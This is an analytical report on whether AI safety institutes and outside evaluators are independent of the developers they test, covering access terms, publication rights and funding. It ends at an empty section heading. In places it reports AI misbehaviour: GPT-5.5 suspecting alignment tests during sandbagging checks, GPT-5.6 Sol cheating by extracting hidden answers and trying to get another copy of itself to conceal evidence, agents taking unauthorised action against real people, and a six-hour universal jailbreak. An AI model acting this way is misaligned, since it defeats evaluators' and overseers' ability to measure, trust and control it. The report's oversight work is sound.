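# The independence of AI safety institutes and third-party evaluators

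## Who evaluates AI developers from outside, and what independence and capture mean

A third-party evaluator is any organisation that tests advanced AI models, or reviews the safety practices behind them, from outside the companies that build those models. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An AI safety institute is a government body that does this work, whatever its official name. Both mostly work under access agreements that developers enter voluntarily.

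Most people learn the results of outside evaluations second-hand, from a developer's system card, which is its own report on a new model's abilities, risks and tests. In it, the developer may say that an outside body tested the model before public release, which is called a pre-deployment evaluation. The reader then has to decide how much this adds to the developer's own word. It could add a lot, or close to nothing if the evaluator had only two days with the model or needed the developer's goodwill to get access to the next one.

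The question became more pressing in autumn 2026. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's science and independence. Key AI companies had by then committed to opening their operations to such evaluators. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addressed how to get useful results from that access.

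### The bodies that do the testing

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. Under its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and is not responsible for a developer's decision to release a system, so the fact that AISI has tested a model does not mean that AISI has approved it.

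Its American counterpart, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the name it was given in 2026 and describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, an unusual duty for an organization that also tests that technology.

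An evaluator such as CAISI can test a model without asking the developer for anything if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. In 2026, CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Britain and the United States both belong to a ten-member network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, that has since replaced "Safety" in its name with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which presents these evaluators as crucial to "trusted adoption" of AI. Developers also want adoption, and a government body can share that interest without taking money from them.

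Among the private organisations, METR is a non-profit that studies AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer, to understand whether developers are on track to lose control of them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its work varies a good deal, so a reader who sees "reviewed by METR" needs to know whether its staff read a document or attacked a system. METR's *Updates* for October and November 2026 include two reviews of sections of a risk report that Anthropic had written about itself. They also include a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

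Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. NIST lists it as a member of its AI Consortium, along with Anthropic and Amazon. SecureBio works on biological risks and has an AI team. Transluce, a non-profit, investigates incidents, runs evaluations and builds software for analysing how agents behave. According to Transluce's *Governance*, it also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. The Forum produced AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the Forum, counts twelve member organisations in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*.

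### Evaluation and audit

The UK government defines an evaluation as a thorough assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties. These include how it could help criminals or weapons-makers, what harm it could do to society in ordinary use, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it has abilities that could let it escape human control.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) sets out the choices the evaluator makes. The evaluator defines the objective, picks tasks that fit it, and fixes the model's settings and the scoring rules so that others can compare the result. The evaluator then repeatedly adjusts the model's instructions and tools to find out how well it can perform at its best, a process called elicitation. Throughout,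 the evaluator keeps logs and checks the test for bugs.

Each of these steps requires judgement, and elicitation requires the most. If the evaluator ends elicitation early, the model scores low and looks safer than it is. The British founding paper already listed evaluators' underestimation of capabilities as a research problem. An evaluator could therefore favour a developer without writing anything false, and perhaps without noticing.

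An auditor compares a practice or claim with a standard written beforehand, as an accountant compares a firm's books with accounting rules, and reports whether it conforms. Two competent auditors should reach the same answer. Most tests of AI models have no agreed pass mark, yet people often confuse evaluations with audits. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) introduced evaluators as professionals who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". A reader could infer that a fixed standard exists and that the developer is the client. Neither is generally true. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

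The developer's reason for bringing in outsiders also matters. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists three purposes: to confirm the developer's claims, to add independence of method, and to supplement its expertise. A virologist whom a developer pays to fill a gap in its knowledge may be very useful without being independent at all. This becomes a problem when the developer presents the virologist's work as confirmation of its claims.

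### Independence in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact if it would reach the same findings with nothing to gain or lose from the developer. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider who knew all its ties to the developer would still trust those findings.

Nobody can observe independence in fact, because it depends on what the evaluator would have written under different circumstances. Rules about independence mostly deal with ownership, contracts, donors and CVs, because outsiders can inspect those. But these don't settle whether an evaluator is independent in fact. A tester who used to work for the developer may report exactly what someone with no ties to it would have reported, and an evaluator whose finances raise no concerns may drop an awkward paragraph because it hopes to be invited to test the next model.

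The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes standards for evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. More than 100 people signed it, including employees of METR, Transluce and SecureBio in a personal capacity. The signatories ask that no frontier AI company own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. They also ask that the evaluator keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest.

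These conditions are sensible, but a body could meet all the specific ones while employing the developer's former staff, relying on donations from the developer's shareholders, and depending on the developer for its next project. The signatories evidently saw part of this problem, since they also ask for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unfavorable report.

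### Capture, and how to show it

Capture is a failure of independence in which a watchdog comes to serve the interests or outlook of those it watches. The idea comes from the study of government regulators, and its usual starting point is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. In his account, an industry with enough political influence will use the state's coercive powers to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices.

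Stigler's example was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened the railroads much more on short hauls than on long ones, so if the railroads influenced the limits, states with longer rail hauls should have allowed heavier trucks. Stigler also expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, the data fitted all three predictions, and together the factors accounted for about half of the variation between states.

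Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". His theory needs some adapting to fit AI evaluators, who cannot license a company or keep a rival out of the market. A developer could gain a lighter test or a reassuring verdict from a friendly evaluator. The closest equivalent among regulators is what Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call corrosive capture, in which firms get weaker rules or enforcement.

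Carpenter and Moss also recount an episode from 1892 that is uncomfortably similar to the case of outside testing. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it got older. Generations of scholars quoted the letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, not that capture happened.

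They think this mistake is common, and compare it to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him argue with his father days before. The argument makes the son a suspect and no more. To claim capture, in their view, a critic ought to:

- offer a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
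- show that the industry acted, with intent, effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the move.

Almost nobody meets this standard of proof. They regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, as the closest case, but even there they find proof of the industry's part elusive. They also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. The same distinction applies to evaluators. A slightly softened report still informs its readers, but a badly compromised one could be worse than no report, because people who trust it become less careful.

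Requiring proof of intent suits AI evaluation less well. A scholar who accuses an industry needs to show what it meant to do, but a reader judging whether a finding is sound does not, because a biased finding is just as misleading when nobody intended the bias.

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes something close to accidental drift. In the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators generally adopted the banks' preferred positions, and many of them seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. Kwak's explanation is that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. When a team from a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution, an employee of the bank's regulator said "No,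 I'm one of you" to an executive who had mistaken the employee for a member of the team.

Kwak supports the mechanisms with experimental evidence, including a finding that Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own randomly formed platoon more than members of other platoons. This is good evidence that group feeling alters behaviour, but it comes from games rather than rule-making. Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove cultural capture decisive in a real case, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. When critics asked for proof that cultural capture happens, Kwak (2016) conceded the point "completely" in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*.

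Still, Kwak expects the effect to grow with the complexity of the issue and shrink with the agency's capacity to work through it, which is a reason to look for it in a field as complex as AI evaluation. It is harder to guess which way the effect would push evaluators. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits often already want to protect the environment when they join. Many AI evaluators likewise chose the work because they fear what AI could do, and some people at the developers they assess share that fear. This shared outlook might make evaluators quick to accept a developer's view of which risks matter, and also quick to find those risks.

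### A tie, a route and a changed finding

This literature suggests that showing a developer has captured an evaluator requires evidence of a tie between them, a way the tie could affect the evaluator's judgement, and a finding that came out differently because of it. Evidence of a tie alone shows that there is a risk of capture, but not that capture has happened.

Bak-Coleman criticises the AI Evaluator Forum because he considers its member organisations deeply intertwined with the AI industry and with charities from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the work on AI risk. One of his examples is Page Hedley, the chief executive of Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. This is a tie to a developer, but its effect is less clear, since a former adviser may leave with loyalty to the company or a grievance against it, and his past role is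 not evidence that any finding changed. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. This connects two evaluators rather than an evaluator and a developer, so when METR and Transluce agree, a reader should not count them as two wholly independent sources.

A changed finding is by far the hardest part to establish. The best substitutes for direct proof are comparisons: between a draft and the version published after the developer commented, between two evaluators of the same model when only one has the tie, or between how an evaluator treats a developer it depends on and how it treats one it does not. These comparisons are easier for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can repeat the test. If there is a tie and a route by which it could affect the finding, but no such comparison, the evaluator's verdict is weaker evidence than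 it looks, though it may still be correct. But a lack of proof does not clear the evaluator, because outsiders rarely see drafts and contracts.

Five ties are worth checking in every case:

- Access: the developer usually decides which model, which internal records and how much time the evaluator gets, and whether to invite it back.
- Publication rights: a developer that can delay, edit or block a report can change what the public learns even if the evaluator's private judgement is sound.
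- Money: fees, donations and free use of models can all give an evaluator something to lose, including when the money arrives through a foundation or a donor with a stake in the developer.
- Staff: people who came from a developer, or hope to work for one, may bring its assumptions with them or hesitate to offend a future employer.
- Political control: a minister or agency head who wants the industry to grow can alter a government institute's priorities, leadership or budget without any developer having to ask.

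## Reading the terms: what an evaluator may see and publish

Access and publication rights are the easiest of these ties to check, because evaluators and developers often write them down. They also affect most of what the public knows about leading models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports since 2023. METR partnered with the developer on twelve of them. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and have downloadable weights.

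When a developer takes part in an evaluation, it helps to ask separately what the evaluator could see and what it could publish, because an arrangement can allow broad access but restrict publication, or the reverse.

### What the evaluator could see

The first term to check is which version of the model the evaluator gets. Developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints, and their abilities can differ a lot. For example, AISI published results from its pre-deployment testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which became the first to complete both of its cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack). The earlier results were correct, but anyone who relied on them would have underestimated what Anthropic's model could do.

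Evaluators often have to take the developer's word for which version of a model they have. SecureBio had several checkpoints of an OpenAI model from June 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". SecureBio reports this as OpenAI's claim and does not vouch for it.

The next question is whether the evaluator tested the model with or without its safeguards. The right choice depends on the claim. An evaluator measuring what a model is able to do needs the safeguards off, because a refusal can look like inability. Testing whether a criminal could misuse the product requires the same safeguards that the public version will have.

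"Without safeguards" can also mean either that the developer has switched off the separate filters around a model or that it has also reduced the model's trained refusals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested that model with the biological content filters switched off, but the model refused so often on one set of practical tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from them. By contrast, OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI each a version that refused less, as well as a checkpoint representative of the launch model.

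Access to a model's raw reasoning matters most when evaluators need to know whether the model is behaving well only because it suspects a test. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers usually keep the full text from ordinary users. Apollo Research tested a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. In these tests, high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release. On one of them the model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, so it looked honest from the scores alone. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it thought this was an alignment test, and some samples named the kind of test. Without the incentive to underperform, no samples contained such signs. The model may still behave the same way when it doesn't suspect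 a test, but the high score is weaker evidence that it would.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces in their evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, released in August 2025.

It is easy to check how long an evaluator had when the dates are published. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI published the system card on 23 April. A week is short for a question as hard as whether a model could help an expert plan a biological attack, and SecureBio didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.

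The computing budget can matter as much as the number of days. In one AISI cyber range, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million. GPT-5.5's scores also kept rising up to the limits AISI had set. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such results as a lower bound.

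Some questions depend on facts about training that outside testing cannot supply. If training penalised suspicious-looking reasoning, clean reasoning is little evidence of what the model is inclined to do. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may only reflect memorisation. An evaluator can look for signs of either problem, but the developer knows what happened in training, and an answer the evaluator repeats from the developer is still the developer's claim.

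The version an evaluator tests may also differ from the one the developer releases, because the developer can change the model, the filters around it or its settings after the evaluation ends. SecureBio noted that the GPT-5.5 checkpoints it tested differed slightly from the released model, and planned to rerun its tests and report any differences as needed. Rerunning the tests is good practice, but the results come too late to inform the release.

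### What the evaluator could publish

A developer may have the right to read a draft and comment, to delete particular details, or to approve the whole text before publication. Only the right to approve lets it stop a report. Published accounts often call all three "review", so readers need the exact wording of the terms to tell which right the developer has.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) sets out OpenAI's policy for outside assessors. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. By default it gives them models intended for the public, with deeper access, for example to "helpful-only" models that answer any request, when it considers this necessary for the evaluation. It offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result.

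The policy covers three kinds of work, which differ in how independent their evidence is. In an independent evaluation, outsiders apply their own methods to the model. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys about it. In a methodology review, outsiders comment on tests that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, because it wanted to know how dangerous somebody could make the model with further training, and few outside organisations have the infrastructure to test that. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to the reviewers' comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. The review probably improved the tests, but the data still came from OpenAI.

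OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which is more useful than any general statement of principle. They give the company considerably more power than its summary of the policy suggests:

- The evaluator must get written approval before any publication. The excerpt does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse.
- OpenAI's confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product, and also the terms of the agreement itself. An evaluator bound by this clause needs permission to tell readers what it signed.
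- Outputs of "non-public models" are confidential, and the definition includes versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date.
- In one of the excerpts, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

Under the definition of non-public models, the confidentiality restriction stops covering results from a version of a model once OpenAI releases that version. But the company doesn't release the helpful-only version or the early checkpoints, so results from those stay confidential unless it agrees otherwise, even though they may be the best evidence of what the model can do. The excerpts are illustrative and seem to come from more than one agreement, so a particular evaluator may have signed different terms.

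An evaluator may also be restricted from saying what it was not shown. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes an internal policy under which staff should avoid even confirming that METR lacks access to something. This is sensible, because if METR denies having one company's new model and declines to comment on another's, a listener can guess which one it has. METR also asks staff to comment on developers only from public information, and to avoid sweeping remarks outside official communications, such as that no lab has anything close to a certain ability. So a METR employee who sounds relaxed or worried about a company in an interview may know something that points the other way but that the policy keeps them from mentioning.

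Written reports can partly solve this. If an evaluator lists everything the developer provided, a reader can compare the list with the access questions and infer that anything missing was probably not provided. OpenAI's 2026 playbook recommends that reports describe the claim under test, the tasks, the system and its safeguards, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for misleading results. This would answer most of the access questions, but the playbook's list doesn't include who approved the text or what the evaluator requested and didn't get.

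Finally, it matters who published the finding, because a summary in a developer's system card can be too short to interpret. CAISI's testing of GPT-5.5 "did not indicate a broad increase" in biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a helpful-only version of GPT-5. That is nearly all the GPT-5.5 card contains about CAISI's biological results. It gives no scores and leaves open whether CAISI found a narrow increase. There may be good security reasons to withhold the details, but outsiders then have very little to assess.

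### What is known of the government agreements

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two American agreements on 29 August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute, CAISI's predecessor, which was to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. If so, either company could have stopped sharing its models without breaching an enforceable agreement.

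MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the renegotiation to directives from the commerce secretary and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme, but does not specify which terms changed. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

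The May announcement answers some of the access questions. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, experts from other parts of government may join the evaluations, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. An evaluator with secret knowledge about weapons can ask better questions about them than a private organisation can, but the public can't check the answers. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had still not released. This count shows that developers share models, but not how long CAISI had with each one, how many findings it published, or whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

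AISI's arrangements are voluntary too. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes in-depth access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI's new agreements. AISI was also the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

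The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, found that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. It also reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Details of a safeguard help AISI attack it, so access to them is useful for testing whether someone could misuse a model. It is less useful for testing whether the model has hidden tendencies of its own, where the training history matters more.

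NIST's two announcements and AISI's account of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI summarise the agreements without quoting them. They don't show whether a developer may edit or delay a government report, how much notice the developer must give before a release, or what happens if it withdraws. Outsiders can read more of the terms for private evaluators, through OpenAI's excerpts and METR's descriptions of its own terms. This is strange, because the two governments signed their agreements on the public's behalf.

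### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2023 METR, then part of a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and people began to describe this as an audit. In 2024 METR said that it had audited neither model and that the work had been informal pilots or research collaborations. All of the work was under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

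Three years after those tests, METR had much better access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the final checkpoint rather than an earlier version. It also had what it calls a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails, and access to the raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running a model as an agent, along with scores from other tests, information about internal incidents and updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire. METR does not state how long it had with the model.

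METR published its results on 26 June 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began a limited preview for a small group of partners that day, at the US government's request, and planned a general release in the following weeks. METR's findings were therefore available before most people could use the model.

Even this access did not produce a clear measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

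| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. It nonetheless concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusions seem reasonable given the trend, but part of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

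The same is true of METR's view on misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI detects and reports overt misbehaviour, it would probably detect something worse. This reasoning holds only if the incidents OpenAI shared were a fair sample and OpenAI had really refrained from training the model's reasoning to look harmless. METR acknowledges that models might learn to evade monitoring, and that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't rule this out because doing so would take deep access to internal systems.

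The terms on publication were much weaker. METR disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential material and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about risk. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

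The approval right should probably not reduce trust in this report very much. METR made a specific denial that a leaked draft could disprove, which is better evidence than silence, and the published text contains several things that OpenAI's communications staff must have disliked. Reports that never appear are a greater worry, because readers see only the ones that OpenAI approved, and an evaluator under a strict agreement might not be free to mention that the company had blocked another.

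Deeper access can also strengthen a developer's approval right. OpenAI had the same power over METR's GPT-5 report in August 2025, and METR said then that this was true of no other report on its website. In both cases, METR said it had accepted the condition because it had received sensitive information. When more of an evaluator's conclusions depend on private material, a developer with this kind of right can block more of them. METR saw too little for a proper evaluation in 2023, but by 2026 it was seeing a great deal that it needed permission to discuss.

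### AISI and GPT-5.5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks and whether its safeguards would stop people from using it to do so.

The terms for the first were good, and the published details give a reader a fair idea of what the result means. AISI had a representative launch checkpoint and a version with reduced refusals. On expert-level tasks, the model succeeded within five attempts 90.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, although the margins of error were wide. In one of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. AISI said the simulation lacked active defences and the model's performance was still improving at the largest budget AISI tried.

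In the safeguard test, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single attack that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it provided to AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

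OpenAI also had evidence from separate attacks it had organised with outside experts. It reported that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns, which suggests that it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about. This evidence doesn't show how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new weakness. AISI's test had put that time at six hours for the earlier version.

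Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that "all we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." This is true of the final configuration, since the outside experts' results also reached the public through OpenAI. The article accepts that the new safeguards may have been robust, and that OpenAI could still monitor accounts and ban suspicious users. Its main complaint is that no company has to listen to an evaluator, and that AISI, which is not a regulator, could not make OpenAI wait for a second test.

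When it comes to publication, this case is more encouraging than METR's. OpenAI disclosed both the jailbreak and the missing verification in its system card, and AISI also reported them, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted. AISI was therefore able to say what it hadn't established. Still, the admission takes up part of one sentence in a very long document. Someone who read only that AISI had tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before release would get the wrong impression, even though the statement is true.

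### The developers' case for limits

Developers have three good reasons to restrict evaluators. The strongest is security. A helpful-only model with advanced hacking or biological skills would be valuable to a criminal, and giving more organisations access creates more places to steal it from. Evaluations can also go wrong without a theft. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it later described changes to its security. METR refers to unreleased models by animal codenames and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model produces. A developer can fairly refuse deep access to an organisation that doesn't take such precautions.

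The second reason is to protect trade secrets. Raw reasoning and training details could help a rival copy a model, and an evaluator may not recognise which details are sensitive. METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure.

Developers also need time to fix the problems evaluators find. If AISI had published its GPT-5.5 jailbreak on the day it worked, anyone who wanted the method would have had it. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and then come back with the results. That cooperation would be difficult without some confidentiality.

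These reasons justify much narrower limits than the ones in OpenAI's contract excerpts. Security justifies vetting evaluators and controlling who can use the model. Trade secrets justify deleting specific details, preferably with a mark to show where. Repairs justify a delay with an end date. None of these reasons requires a general right to approve the text, and it's hard to see how any of them requires an evaluator to keep the terms of its own contract secret.

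A developer could reply that details and conclusions are hard to separate, because competitors can learn about a future product even from a bare statement that an unreleased model can do something new. The developer could also say that it would share less without a right of approval. METR has some sympathy with this, and supports trying evaluations "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship".

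At least four developers have been willing to give an evaluator deep access without a veto over its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and a wide range of non-public information. None of them had the right to approve the public report, but they could delete or anonymise their own non-public information. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

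Any company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The report includes only the four companies that stayed, so a reader can't tell whether any others joined and then left.

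## Tracing the money behind an evaluator

OpenAI calls the evaluator a "Supplier" in the contract excerpts it published. The word fits some evaluators, because OpenAI pays them for the work. Others refuse fees and rely on donations, so a reader needs to know who the donors are and whether they own part of an AI company. Money directly from the developer is the easiest to notice, so it makes sense to trace it first and then look at less direct sources.

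### Fees, products and free tokens

OpenAI pays assessors in cash, credits for using its models, or both. The payment doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator on a flat fee may still want the next contract. How much this matters depends mostly on the fee's share of the evaluator's income. A start-up with only two clients probably can't risk annoying one of them the way a laboratory with fifty can.

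Refusing fees does less for an evaluator's independence than one might expect, because the company controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or only opts in to one, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out.

A developer can also pay for a benchmark rather than an evaluation of its model. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, created the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and owns them. OpenAI can see the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI holds back. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the contributing mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's funding and access, which became public only on the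 day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

OpenAI's access to the answers doesn't show that it trained o3 on them. The 50 withheld questions can be used to check, since a model that had memorised the others should do noticeably worse on the withheld ones. But outsiders had no reason to ask for that check until the day of the announcement.

Epoch AI now publishes *Funders*, a dated list of its larger donors and clients. *Funders* includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, and a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients, and it considers editorial independence when choosing them. It also invests some of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. These are part of a diversified portfolio, so no single result is likely to change the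 portfolio's value much, but Epoch AI would lose money if confidence in AI fell generally.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. Apollo Research sells a monitoring product. A developer that bought it could respond to an unwelcome report by cancelling the subscription, and the evaluation contract would not reveal that risk. The product could also bias Apollo against a developer, because a firm that sells monitoring has a commercial reason to find a potential customer's existing monitoring inadequate. Apollo is currently assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers. Anyone weighing Apollo's findings on this subject should therefore want to know which developers are its customers.

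Apollo Research has had both government and developer clients since its early days. It says that AISI contracted it to develop tests for deception, and that it also tried to break OpenAI's system for customising models before its release. Government contracts make an evaluator less dependent on developers but more dependent on public budgets.

Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR had not accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations because it wanted to remain independent. But METR does use "significant free tokens" from them. OpenAI counts credits for using its models as compensation, while METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who sees only METR's could miss that it receives something of value.

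The tokens matter less when METR uses them to test the models of the company that supplied them, much as a carmaker might lend a car for a road test. But METR also uses free tokens for its wider research and engineering. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to pay for that work or drop some of it. METR doesn't publish what the tokens are worth, so outsiders can't tell how much this would affect it.

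Free tokens can also affect a finding more directly. Scores in AISI's cyber tests kept rising as it raised the computing budget, so a developer could make its model look less capable by giving an evaluator too few tokens, without changing the report. An evaluator that buys its own tokens can keep raising the budget until scores level off, if it can afford to.

### Goodfire, its investor and its would-be buyer

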